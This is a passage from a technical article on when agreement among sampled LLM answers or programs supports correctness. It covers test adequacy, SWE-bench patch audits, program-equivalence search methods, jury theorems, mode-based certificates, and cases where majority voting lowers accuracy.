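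Many bugs affect far fewer inputs than that, because they occur only at a boundary. Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, use a task in which a program counts the passengers who are older than 60. If one program checks for "greater than 60" and another for "at least 60", their counts differ only when a passenger is exactly 60. With one passenger per test and a random age from 0 to 99, $q$ is 0.01, and 50 tests miss the bug 61% of the time. If the input could be any 32-bit integer, $q$ would be about one in four billion, and 50 random tests would almost certainly miss the bug.

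A single test with a 60-year-old passenger always finds the bug. Targeted inputs help because they raise $q$ for the tests that run. This is probably why five well-chosen inputs did almost as well as fifty in Jiang and colleagues' Gemini experiment. Larger inputs can also help. A list of 20 random passengers includes a 60-year-old 18% of the time, so 50 such lists would all miss the bug only about once in 23,000 attempts.

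The value of $q$ depends on both the programs and the source of the inputs. Random lists would expose the tie-breaking difference almost immediately. Ten numbers drawn from a million hardly ever repeat, so all ten tie with a count of one, and the two groups of programs disagree on 90% of such lists. Hand-written examples are more likely to miss the difference, because someone illustrating "the most frequent element" would usually pick a list in which one element appears more often than any other.

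Measuring how much of the code the tests run does not solve the problem either. Tests with passengers aged 30 and 70 run every branch of both programs, and the outputs still match.

### Patches that pass the tests and behave differently

Software engineers met this problem before language models wrote much code. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) cites a 2015 study in which Martinez and colleagues inspected 84 automatically generated bug fixes for Java programs. All 84 passed the tests, but only 11 were correct. For code from language models, the best-known early demonstration is EvalPlus, which Jiawei Liu and colleagues published in 2023. They used a language model and automatic changes to existing inputs to extend the tests of HumanEval and MBPP, creating the HumanEval+ and MBPP+ benchmarks. HumanEval+ has about 80 times as many tests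 as HumanEval, and *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure.

Much of the later evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which a coding agent writes a patch (a set of code changes) to fix a real issue from one of 12 Python projects. The benchmark accepts the patch if it passes the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers screened for quality.

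Wang, Pradel and Liu studied 877 accepted patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. They ran the projects' other tests, which the benchmark skips, and 7.8% of the accepted patches failed. They also built PatchDiff, which compares each patch with the developers' own. PatchDiff prompts GPT-4o mini to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other, using both patches and records of the function calls that reach the changed code. It runs each test 20 times per patch and removes tests with unstable results. With this method, they found that 29.6% of the accepted patches behaved differently from the developers' patches.

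The researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51 because the issue did not specify the behaviour in question. For example, one issue was about a crash when saving a figure from a plotting library. The agent's patch and the developers' patch both fixed the crash, but only the developers' patch kept the figure's drawing canvas accessible after the figure was reloaded. The issue did not mention the canvas so, as with tied values, the test revealed a real difference without showing which behaviour was right.

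From this sample, Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate that 11% of accepted patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' scores by about six percentage points. The estimate counts every undecided patch as acceptable; if all of them were wrong, the figure would be about 31%. Of the 77 patches, 21 differed because the agent had changed something that the developers had not, and only 4 because it had left out a change the developers had made.

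PatchDiff's tests target the changed code, which seems to help them reveal differences. On 133 patches that two general-purpose test generators could in principle handle, PatchDiff found differences in 56 and the generators found none. This comparison somewhat overstates PatchDiff's advantage, because the better generator produced tests for only 40 of the patches.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also had a language model write extra tests, and flagged a task whenever an agent's patch and the developers' patch gave different results. Two of the researchers then reviewed each discrepancy. One task required a curve-fitting function to handle missing data, but the original test covered only missing values in both inputs, x and y. An agent's patch passed that test but raised an error when only x had missing values.

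The researchers found too few tests on 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, where the new tests rejected 92 of 584 accepted patches (16%). On SWE-bench Lite, a different subset, they found 23 such tasks among 300, and the new tests rejected 170 of 599 patches (28%). These rates apply only to the tasks with weak tests. The study's total of 345 wrongly accepted patches also includes some found when the researchers repaired the software that reads the test logs.

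SWE-ABS, by Yu and colleagues, used a more aggressive search and found many more wrong patches among those the tests had accepted. A model wrote deliberately wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to reject them. This strengthened the tests for half of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of 11,041 accepted patches from 30 leading agents, the new tests rejected 2,184, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

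One task in that study involved passing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so 25 patches that failed to convert other kinds of value still passed it. Grouping the patches by their results on that test would have put these 25 in the same cluster as the correct ones.

These stricter tests can also reject valid patches, because they use the developers' solution as the standard. In the tie-breaking example, a test written from a solution that returns the smallest value would reject six reasonable programs. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the SWE-ABS researchers inspected all 500 tasks before their main evaluation and found that 53 had new tests tied to details of the developers' patch. They revised or removed those tests, but the count of 2,184 still depends on their judgment of what each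 issue required.

The original tests and task descriptions have similar problems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an audit by Wang, Xu and He that found a mismatch between the issue and the developers' changes in 13.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* notes that tests in the original SWE-bench sometimes covered only one of several valid interpretations. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, that found 15% to 24% of its tasks unsolvable because the task was ambiguous or the tests were too narrow. Some tests required the exact class names that the developers had used.

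### Ways to search for differences inside a cluster

A user with ten sampled programs usually has no developers' solution to compare them with, but can still compare the programs with one another in four main ways.

In *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs*, Allamanis and Yin (2025) give a language model the source code of two programs and ask for inputs, called probes, that might make the programs behave differently. Their tool, ProbeGen, runs both programs and returns the outputs to the model, which tries again if they match. One differing output disproves equivalence, but the programs may still differ if the search finds none.

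The researchers tested ProbeGen on about 10,000 model-written programs for LBPP, a set of Python tasks with reference solutions. ProbeGen found a significant difference from the reference in 24.3% of the programs that had passed the benchmark's tests. Human reviewers agreed that the difference mattered in 77.1% of the cases they checked, which lowers the estimate to 18.7%. The rate in ordinary use may be lower, because the researchers prompted for a variety of mistakes, for example by telling the models to write as a "careless" or "tired" programmer.

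In one task, a program has to decide whether a character can cross a map with holes by following a list of directions, taking at least one step in each direction. One program passed all the tests but wrongly allowed zero steps. On its second attempt, ProbeGen produced a map on which the first direction, "right", led to a dead end. The reference solution returned False, but the faulty program skipped the move and returned True.

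In another task, the program must count how many times one string occurs in another, ignoring case. Three rounds of ordinary strings produced no difference. In the fourth round, the model tried the Greek capital sigma, whose lower-case form is ς at the end of a word and σ elsewhere. When searching for "ΣΣ" in "ΣΣΣΣ", one program converted each letter to lower case separately and found three matches. The other converted whole strings, so it searched for "σς" in "σσσς" and found one. Allamanis and Yin point out that this might not matter in a student exercise but could matter in software for several languages.

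ProbeGen needs up to 21 model calls per comparison and still misses some differences. On 5.9% of the programs that both methods could run, the ordinary unit tests found a fault and ProbeGen did not.

**Differential fuzzing.** He and colleagues use coverage-guided fuzzing, which takes less compute than calling a model and reaches deeply nested branches that purely random inputs tend to miss. However, they fuzz only one of the candidate programs and run the others on the resulting inputs. If another candidate has a special-case branch that the fuzzed program lacks, coverage does not guide the fuzzer to that case. Coverage also does not reliably lead the fuzzer to an exact boundary such as 60, whereas a model that reads both programs can detect that one has ">" where the other has "≥".

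**Bounded symbolic execution.** Like Cho and colleagues, Sharma and David run programs on symbols to look for an input that separates them. They search paths up to a fixed depth. If the tool models the code correctly and finds no such input, the programs agree on every input that follows those paths, which no number of individual tests can establish. The search would find the tie-breaking difference at a shallow depth, since the list [2, 1] reveals it. It can miss a difference that appears only on long inputs. For example, a recursive program may work on short lists but exceed Python's limit on nested calls and crash on a list of several thousand elements.

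**A language model as judge.** A model can also read two programs and judge whether they are equivalent without running them. This is useful when code needs a private database or other software unavailable for testing. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, compared such a judge with the entailment classifiers that researchers use to group written answers. They drew eleven responses per problem, one greedy and ten at a temperature of 1.0, from five Gemini and GPT-4o models.

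The entailment classifier hardly worked on code. It put all eleven programs in a single cluster on more than 80% of the Python and SQL problems, but this apparent unanimity came from its inability to tell programs apart. On Python, entropy computed from these clusters predicted correctness little better than chance for four of the five models, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged equivalence instead, the AUROC was 0.83 to 0.86 for all five.

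To check the judge, Bouchard and colleagues ran the programs and measured *purity*, the share of clusters with two or more programs in which all the programs gave the same results. Purity was 96.1% on Python for both the strongest and the weakest model they checked, and 96.7% and 93.1% respectively on SQL. These scores suggest that the judge can distinguish programs. A rule that merged everything would score this well only if the samples mostly behaved alike, which seems unlikely for the weaker Python model because it solved only about half of the problems.

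High purity does not rule out false equivalence, because the check uses a finite set of tests. A cluster of all ten tie-breaking programs would count as pure if no test contained a tie that separates them. The SQL check is weaker because it records only whether each query passed, so two queries that return different wrong results count as matching. The main Python figures also leave out problems on which any program crashed, and including those problems lowers purity to between 93.5% and 94.7%.

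Purity also doesn't measure how often the judge puts equivalent programs in separate clusters. On Python, the judge separated 10% to 18% of programs from others with identical test outputs. On SQL, it separated 42% to 45% of correct queries from the main group. These figures are upper limits on this error, since some of those programs may differ on inputs outside the tests. A pure cluster can also be entirely wrong, because purity measures only whether its members agree.

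| Method | What a result of "no difference" covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Probe generation | the inputs that the model proposed | cost, and differences on invalid inputs |
| Differential fuzzing | the inputs that the fuzzer generated | exact boundaries and special cases |
| Bounded symbolic execution | all inputs on the paths explored | long inputs and code that the tool cannot model |
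| Language model as judge | no inputs, because nothing runs | mistakes in both directions |

### Which differences matter

A thorough enough search will often find some difference between two programs, but many of these differences are harmless. If a task asks for the positions of certain items and does not specify an order, [3, 4] and [4, 3] are both correct. Two programs may also round the last digit of a decimal differently, or handle an invalid input differently, such as a negative number of students. Without a filter for such cases, ProbeGen would have found differences from the reference solution in 43% of the test-passing programs. Random inputs from a standard testing library revealed differences in 72% of those it could run, largely because the library had no description of which inputs were valid.

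Splitting clusters over harmless differences can remove the benefit of voting. When Allamanis and Yin used ProbeGen to group programs and choose from the largest cluster, 44.6% of the chosen programs passed the tests, compared with 40.6% without grouping. The figure fell back to 40.6% when they turned off the filter that screens out harmless differences. However, the filter is a language model, and even two human reviewers did not always agree on which differences were important.

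Exact comparison works especially poorly for programs that use random numbers or have several valid outputs. He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, found it too brittle for BigCodeBench, a benchmark with many such tasks, and instead grouped programs by whether their results met conditions in the specification. For simpler tasks, they measured the share of inputs on which two programs differ. If the tie-breaking programs disagreed on one input in ten, their distance would be 0.1 rather than 1. This measure distinguishes slight from complete disagreement, but it doesn't account for how harmful each difference is. A payment program that fails on one input in a thousand may be worse than one that formats every receipt differently.

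Some serious differences do not appear in the outputs at all, so more inputs of the same kind will not reveal them:

- **Resource use.** One program for the most frequent element may go through the whole list again for every item, while another keeps a running count. Both finish instantly on ten items, but on a million the repeated search can take about a trillion steps.
- **Side effects.** A program that returns the smallest tied value might sort the list first. If it sorts the caller's own list instead of a copy, it returns the right answer and leaves the caller's data in a different order.
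- **Security.** A program that pastes a user's name into a database query works as well on ordinary names as one that passes the name separately. But an attacker can type database commands instead of a name, and the first program may run them.

A test harness can catch some of these problems if it measures running time on large inputs, compares the caller's data before and after each run, and includes hostile text among the inputs. But software maintainers also judge qualities that are harder to test. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject about half of the test-passing patches that agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 wrote for SWE-bench Verified. Unlike human developers, the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what they can do.

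## How much a unanimous vote can prove

The shared answer may be wrong even if all the samples really do agree, meaning that the equivalence rule made no mistakes and a thorough search found no differences inside the cluster. Mathematicians who study voting have long asked how far agreement supports an answer, starting with juries and elections.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published a theorem about voters who choose between two options, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its two conditions:

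- **Competence:** every voter has the same probability $p$ of being right, and $p$ is above one half.
- **Independence:** whether one voter is right gives no information about whether the others are.

For an odd number $n$ of voters, the probability that the majority is right is then

$$P_n = \sum_{j=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}$$

which rises with $n$ and approaches 1. At $p = 0.6$, a majority of 11 voters is right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. If $p$ is below one half, extra voters do harm. At $p = 0.4$, the majority is right 25% of the time with 11 voters and 2% of the time with 101.

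Jurors who never speak to each other can still fail to be independent, because the same lying witness can mislead them all. One remedy is to consider only cases with the same evidence, where one juror's mistake gives no further information about another's. But competence then requires jurors to be right more often than wrong on each body of evidence separately, and those who heard a convincing liar probably are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved from weaker premises that large groups are better than small ones but still fallible.

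Repeated samples from one model are an extreme case of this tension. If the question, model, prompt and sampler settings are fixed, each sample uses fresh random numbers, so the samples are independent almost by construction. But the competence condition fails on some questions, where the model is more likely to be wrong than right, and taking more samples does not change that.

*Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models with Self-Consistency-Based Hallucination Detection* (2025) treats an average error rate of 20% to 30% as the chance of error on every question, and concludes that five to ten samples bring the error of a majority vote below 1%. But a model that is always right on 70% of questions and always wrong on the rest also has a 30% error rate, and voting would not reduce it. The arithmetic is also wrong. By the paper's own bound, $e^{-k(1-2\tau)^2/2}$ for $k$ samples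 and error rate $\tau$, a model with a 30% error rate needs 58 samples to bring the error of the vote below 1%, but the paper gives 12.

### Convergence to the model's most likely answer

Most questions have more than two possible answers. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) extended the theorem to plurality votes over any number of options. If each voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any other single option, the correct option is the most likely to win, and its chance of winning approaches 1 as voters are added. This can hold even when each voter's chance of choosing correctly is well below one half.

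The table compares two questions on which a single vote is right 40% of the time. The first row comes from List and Goodin, and the second follows from their figures for two options.

| Probability of each answer, correct one first | 11 votes | 51 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 51% | 77% | 87% |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 25% | 7% | 2% |

With more votes, the correct answer wins more often on the first question and less often on the second. In both cases the vote converges to the *mode*, the answer that the model is most likely to give. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, call plurality voting a "mode amplifier". They show that if the mode is a wrong answer with probability $p_w$, and the correct answer has probability $p_c$, then a vote over $b$ samples is correct with probability at most

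$$\left(1 - (\sqrt{p_w} - \sqrt{p_c})^2\right)^b$$

which shrinks exponentially as $b$ grows. With unlimited samples, the accuracy of voting is simply the share of questions on which the mode is correct, leaving aside exact ties.

Voting can get close to this limit with few samples. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model, on MATH-500. Its plurality answer was right on 36.0% of the problems with 10 samples, 37.6% with 50 and 36.6% with 100. Li and Long took nine samples per problem from GPT-4.1 mini and found that a wrong answer won the vote on 28.4% of the same problems. Their limit of 1,024 tokens per sample may have cut some solutions short.

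### What n matching samples establish

Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives a particular answer to a fixed question. The chance that $n$ independent samples all give that answer is $q^n$. If they do all give it, any value of $q$ for which $q^n$ is below 5% becomes implausible, which leaves a 95% lower bound of

$$q \ge 0.05^{1/n}$$

For a unanimous vote, the bound is 0.69 with 8 samples, 0.82 with 15 and 0.94 with 50. The same calculation gives the limit on what 50 matching tests can rule out about two programs.

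Finding the model's most likely answer takes fewer samples than showing that $q$ is close to 1. Any other answer has a probability of at most one half, so the chance that five samples all match on such an answer is at most 1 in 32. Five unanimous samples therefore identify the most likely answer with better than 95% confidence.

None of these calculations uses the correct answer. The bound applies to how often the model gives an answer, and a model can give a wrong answer very often. A thousand samples would give a very precise estimate of $q$ but no information about whether the answer is right.

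The bound also requires the samples to be independent draws from one fixed distribution. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this assumption accounts for agreement on wrong answers. They used some runs to estimate how often a model gives each answer to a question, simulated independent votes at those rates, and compared the resulting agreement with that in a held-out run. For five open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, all sampled under one protocol, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement.

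For GPT-4.1 it reproduced 81% to 93% on a multiple-choice science test and 59% to 78% on a mathematics contest. Ding's GPT-4.1 samples came from many different prompts, so the model's preferences could well have differed from run to run. A simulation that allowed for such differences more than accounted for the remaining agreement. The two sets of data differ in both model and protocol, so Zhang and colleagues could not determine which difference mattered. The result is still a reason to apply the bound only to samples that share a prompt and settings.

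### Certificates for a vote that is not unanimous

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan derive similar guarantees for split votes. If there are $k$ possible answers and the mode leads the runner-up by $\delta$ in probability, the chance that a vote over $n$ samples returns something other than the mode is at most

$$(k-1)\,e^{-n\delta^2/2}$$

Suppose the four possible answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The lead is 0.2, so the formula requires 205 samples to reduce the chance of missing the mode to 5%. A sharper bound in the same paper, which uses the individual probabilities, gives 117. Both bounds are cautious, since in List and Goodin's exact calculation for these probabilities, the leading option wins 93.9% of the time with 51 votes and 98.7% with 101.

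Halving the gap $\delta$ between the two leading answers quadruples the number of samples the formula requires. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that this $1/\delta^2$ growth is unavoidable in the worst case.

In practice nobody knows the lead in advance, so Cordero-Encinar and Duncan propose the Martingale Majority Certificate, a rule for deciding when to stop sampling. It keeps two running scores, one comparing the leading answer with the runner-up and the other comparing it with all the remaining answers together. Each score behaves like a gambler's stake that starts at 1, grows when the next sample matches the leader, and shrinks when it matches the competition. If the leader is not really ahead, the bets are fair at best, and the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Sampling stops once both scores reach 20. Because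 the 5% limit covers the whole run, a user can check the votes after every sample without weakening the guarantee.

Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, extend this approach to questions with an unknown and possibly infinite set of answers. Their method must allow for a rival answer that is more likely than the leader but has not appeared yet. An answer with probability $u$ stays unseen for $t$ samples with probability $(1-u)^t$, so the chance that a strong rival remains unseen falls quickly as samples accumulate. Before sampling begins, the user must name the answer to be certified.

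All of these certificates concern the mode. Ota and colleagues describe theirs as "a guarantee distinct from answer correctness", but the wording in other papers is easy to misread. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan write at one point that enough samples guarantee a "correct" vote, meaning one that returns the mode. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* assumes in its proof that the most likely answer is correct.

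### Why 64 samples can be no better than 8

To get from a model's habits to the truth, one needs to know how often those habits are wrong. Consider an invented model that faces three kinds of question:

| Kind of question | Share of questions | Behaviour of each sample |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70% | right with probability 0.95 |
| Hard | 20% | right with probability 0.4, with errors scattered over many answers |
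| Trap | 10% | gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.95 |

Samples can agree on the right answer to an easy question or, rarely, to a hard one. They can agree on a wrong answer only on a trap question, if one ignores the tiny chance that scattered errors all match. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a unanimous answer is right is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.95^n + 0.2 \times 0.4^n}{0.7 \times 0.95^n + 0.2 \times 0.4^n + 0.1 \times 0.95^n}$$

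For $n = 8$, the samples agree on a right answer to 46.5% of all questions and on a wrong answer to 6.6%, so a unanimous answer is right with probability 0.875. Hard questions hardly matter, because eight samples agree on the right answer to one of them less than once in a thousand attempts. For larger $n$ they matter even less, and the factor $0.95^n$ cancels from the remaining terms:

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.95^n}{0.7 \times 0.95^n + 0.1 \times 0.95^n} = \frac{0.7}{0.7 + 0.1} = 0.875$$

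A unanimous answer from 64 samples therefore has the same 0.875 probability of being correct. The probability is slightly higher for two matching samples, at 0.880, because hard questions still contribute some right answers, and it falls toward 0.875 as the number of samples grows. Eight samples are unanimous on 53% of the questions and 64 samples on only 3%, so requiring 64 matching samples rejects most of the answers that requiring eight would accept, without making the rest any more reliable.

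In the example, eight matching samples are wrong once in eight cases. A single sample from this model is right 74.5% of the time on average. If that were the chance of success on every question, eight matching samples would be wrong only about once in 5,300 cases, even with only two possible answers.

The probability stays level only because the model gives its wrong answer to a trap question exactly as consistently as it gives the right answer to an easy one. Changing the 0.95 for trap questions has a large effect at 64 samples:

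| Probability of the shared wrong answer | 8 samples agree | 64 samples agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.5% right | 99.6% right |
| 0.95 | 87.5% right | 87.5% right |
| 0.99 | 83.4% right | 33.3% right |

Requiring a long unanimous run filters out wrong answers if they are a little less stable across samples than right ones, but it filters out right answers if the wrong ones are a little more stable. The votes alone can't show which case applies. Drawing some of the samples from another model helps only if that model doesn't make the same mistakes.

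Questions with known answers supply the missing information. Suppose someone takes $n$ random questions on which the samples were unanimous, checks the answers against a key and finds them all right. Each trial is now a different question, so the bound $0.05^{1/n}$ applies to the share of unanimous answers that are right. With 59 such questions, the bound passes 95%. It holds only for future questions from the same source, and it applies to their average, not to any particular question.

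### When more unanimous witnesses lower confidence

The bottom row of the table, where confidence falls as agreement grows, has a precedent outside AI. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed police line-ups. Using experimental data, they assumed that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also assumed that 1% of line-ups are biased, for example because the suspect stands out from the others. In a biased line-up, every witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not.

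If the odds of guilt start out even, three unanimous witnesses raise the probability of guilt to about 94%. Further unanimous witnesses lower it, to 59% after ten and 52% after thirteen. Witnesses at a fair line-up are unreliable, so ten would all identify a guilty suspect only about once in 700 cases. At a biased line-up, ten would agree about a third of the time. Although biased line-ups are rare, a biased line-up is therefore the more likely explanation when ten witnesses agree, and an identification at a biased line-up is no evidence of guilt. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks at five witnesses instead of three, and ten are still weaker evidence than three.

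Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule in the Talmud for the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which tried most capital cases with 23 judges. If all the judges voted to convict, the court acquitted the defendant. In the model, a unanimous vote suggests that something has gone wrong with the trial.

Several assumptions of the line-up model fit repeated samples well. In the model, a hidden fault affects all the witnesses at once, as a trap question affects all the samples. Given the fault, the witnesses answer independently, which is more realistic for samples than for people. The fault is also rare and cannot be detected from any single answer.

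The fall in confidence rests on a less secure assumption, that agreement is more likely when something has gone wrong than when everything is working. That is plausible for eyewitnesses, who often fail to recognise a guilty person, but a model may answer an easy question correctly almost every time. Althoubi found that turning on reasoning made wrong answers to the same question match more often. This makes the lower rows of the table more plausible, but it does not show that wrong answers are more stable than right ones.

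Another example from Gunn and colleagues fits models better in this respect. Cryptographic software often checks whether a number is prime by repeating a randomised test. A prime always passes, and a composite number passes each round with probability of at most one quarter, so 64 rounds should let a composite through with probability of at most $4^{-64}$. But if a memory error changes one critical bit of the program, it may accept every number. When this happens with probability $p_f$, the chance of accepting a composite after $k$ rounds is

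$$4^{-k}(1 - p_f) + p_f$$

which never drops below $p_f$. Gunn and colleagues estimate $p_f$ at about $2.6 \times 10^{-13}$ for a program that has been in memory for a month, more than $2^{80}$ times the intended risk. Since true primes always pass, extra rounds never lower confidence in a number. They just stop raising it, as extra samples do when the model is equally consistent on easy and trap questions.

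Trap questions can lower confidence further than a biased line-up can. A biased line-up carries no information, so confidence falls back towards the starting odds of 50%. The agreed answer to a trap question is always wrong, so confidence can fall much lower, as in the 33.3% entry of the table. Gunn and colleagues also note that if a faulty test still slightly favours the truth, enough repetitions will eventually restore confidence. No number of repetitions will restore it on a trap question, because the samples favour the wrong answer.

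### When unanimity guarantees correctness

Unanimity can be conclusive if the voters are all the candidate models that fit the training data, rather than a sample of answers. *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) describes a system that translates phrases such as "area of Ohio" into the terms of a database query. A few training examples usually fit many mappings from words to query terms, and the system considers all of these mappings. If they all translate a new phrase the same way, it returns that translation. Otherwise it answers "don't know".

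A unanimous translation is guaranteed to be right if the true mapping belongs to the family under consideration and the training examples contain no errors. The true mapping then fits the examples, so it is one of the voters. If all the voters agree, they agree with the true mapping.

Suppose the training examples cover "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa". They may not determine what each word means, but every mapping that fits them gives the same translation of "area of Ohio". That translation equals the translation of "cities in Ohio", minus that of "cities in Iowa", plus that of "area of Iowa".

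The set of mappings that vote can be infinite, but the system checks only two of them. It picks the two at random in a way that makes them disagree about a phrase, with probability 1, if any mappings in the set do. Two matching votes therefore establish more here than 64 matching samples from a language model, because they show with probability 1 that the whole set agrees, and the set is known to contain the correct mapping.

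On GeoQuery, a standard set of geography questions, everything the system returned was right, and it recovered 70% of the individual query terms and 59% of the complete queries. The data did not fully satisfy the proof's assumptions, so the proof did not guarantee that everything returned would be right. Khani and colleagues also show how to keep the guarantee when the training data contain a limited number of errors. The system lets every mapping vote that fits the examples with no more than that number of errors. This keeps the true mapping in the vote, but the system answers "don't know" more often.

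Samples from a language model aren't guaranteed to include the right answer. Eight samples may all omit it, and on a trap question a ninth will almost certainly omit it too. If at least one program in a set were known to be correct, any output that all the programs gave for an input would be right, even if nobody knew which program was the correct one. But often none of the programs is correct, as happened on just over half of the problems in Launer and colleagues' experiment with 64 programs per problem.

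## Choosing an answer when the samples disagree

When samples disagree, at least one is wrong, unless the question has several right answers. How the votes divide gives a rough idea of why they disagree.

Suppose 13 of 16 samples give one answer and the other three give three different answers. Those three look like random errors, such as arithmetic slips, which rarely produce the same value. A plurality vote discards them, but the leading answer can still be a mistake that the model makes most of the time.

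Two large clusters of answers suggest a more systematic cause. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Asked 99 times who wrote the novel *Intensity*, the model named Stephen King 47 times and Dean Koontz, the right author, 42 times. The model probably associates this kind of book with the more famous writer. An ambiguous question can produce the same pattern, as with the programs that split six to four over how to handle tied values. The counts do not distinguish a misconception from an ambiguity, but rewording the question may. If the samples converge on one answer once the question specifies how to handle ties, the ambiguous wording caused the split.

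If no answer gets more than two or three votes out of 16, the question is probably too hard for the model, and abstaining is usually better than returning an answer that leads by one vote. Before abstaining, it helps to read the raw answers, because a strict equivalence rule can count different ways of writing the same answer as separate answers.

When a vote picks a wrong answer, that answer often fails to win a majority of new responses from the same model. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) took a vote over 16 responses from each of three open reasoning models on each of 150 competition-maths questions, then drew eight more responses from the same model. When the first vote was wrong, no answer got five or more of the eight new votes in 65% of cases, and the same wrong answer did in 31%. When the first vote was right, their figures imply that the right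 answer got at least five new votes about 89% of the time.

### Correct answers that lose the vote

A plurality answer can be right only if at least one sample is right, so plurality accuracy never exceeds pass@k. The difference is the share of questions on which a correct answer appeared but lost the vote. In Ma and Zhang's data, the vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and the correct answer was among the 16 responses in 87.7%. A correct answer therefore lost the vote in 9.3% of cases, which is 43% of the cases where the vote was wrong. In the other 57%, none of the samples was correct, so no method that only chooses among them could have succeeded.

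On multiple-choice tests, the gap overstates what better selection could achieve. Sixteen random guesses at a four-option question include the right option 99% of the time, but nothing in them shows which guess was right.

Overriding the vote can recover a correct minority answer, but it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Ma and Zhang count the corrections as rescues and the new errors as regressions. Their simplest method overrides the vote when at least five of the eight new responses agree on a different answer. It raised accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and when they required seven matching responses, it never changed an answer.

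Using programs worked better. Each model wrote eight programs to compute the answer, and an override required six matching outputs. This produced 2.6 rescues per 100 cases and no regressions. In a control with one of the models, running the programs gained 3.3 points, while asking the model to predict their outputs changed no answers. The gain came from only five questions, so it is weak evidence that running them made the difference.

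A stronger model can also choose among the leading answers, but the results are less predictable. When gpt-oss-120b picked from an 8B model's five most common answers, accuracy rose by 4.9 points on the test questions but fell by 1.1 points on the development questions.

### When voting lowers accuracy on most questions

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how voting affected accuracy on each question. The study used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and two small models without a reasoning mode, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Bahuguna drew 64 samples per question at a temperature of 0.7 and compared the expected accuracy of one sample with that of a vote over 64.

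Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Bahuguna used 47 of the questions to form hypotheses, then predicted that voting would lower accuracy on at least a third of the other 151. It did so on 60.3% of them for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama.

Five invented questions show how voting can hurt most questions and still raise the average:

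| Questions | Probability of each answer, correct one first | One sample correct | Vote over many samples correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.3, 0.7 | 30% | almost never |
| Two | 0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 50% | almost always |
| Average of all five | | 38% | 40% |

Three questions lose 30 points each and two gain 50 each, so the average across the five rises by two points. In Bahuguna's data, the largest loss on one question was 47 points and the largest gain was 70.

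The high rates follow almost directly from the models' low accuracy. With enough samples, voting does harm wherever the most likely answer is wrong and the right one has any chance of being sampled. Qwen's vote was wrong on 63% of the questions, so voting was bound to do harm on most of them unless there were many that the model never got right. The votes of Ma and Zhang's stronger models were wrong in only 22% of cases, so voting could do this kind of harm on at most about a fifth of their questions.

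The count also gives a fall from 2% to zero the same weight as a fall of 47 points. The average is the better guide for someone who wants as many right answers as possible, and it favours voting. The count is useful because it shows that more samples can make the answer to a particular question worse.

### Two failed gates and a corrected explanation

Qwen would have reached 48.6% accuracy and Llama 44.0% if the best number of samples for each question had been known in advance. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the same samples were used both to choose that number and to measure the result. After checking for this inflation, Bahuguna puts the possible gain over a single sample at 10 to 12 percentage points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama.

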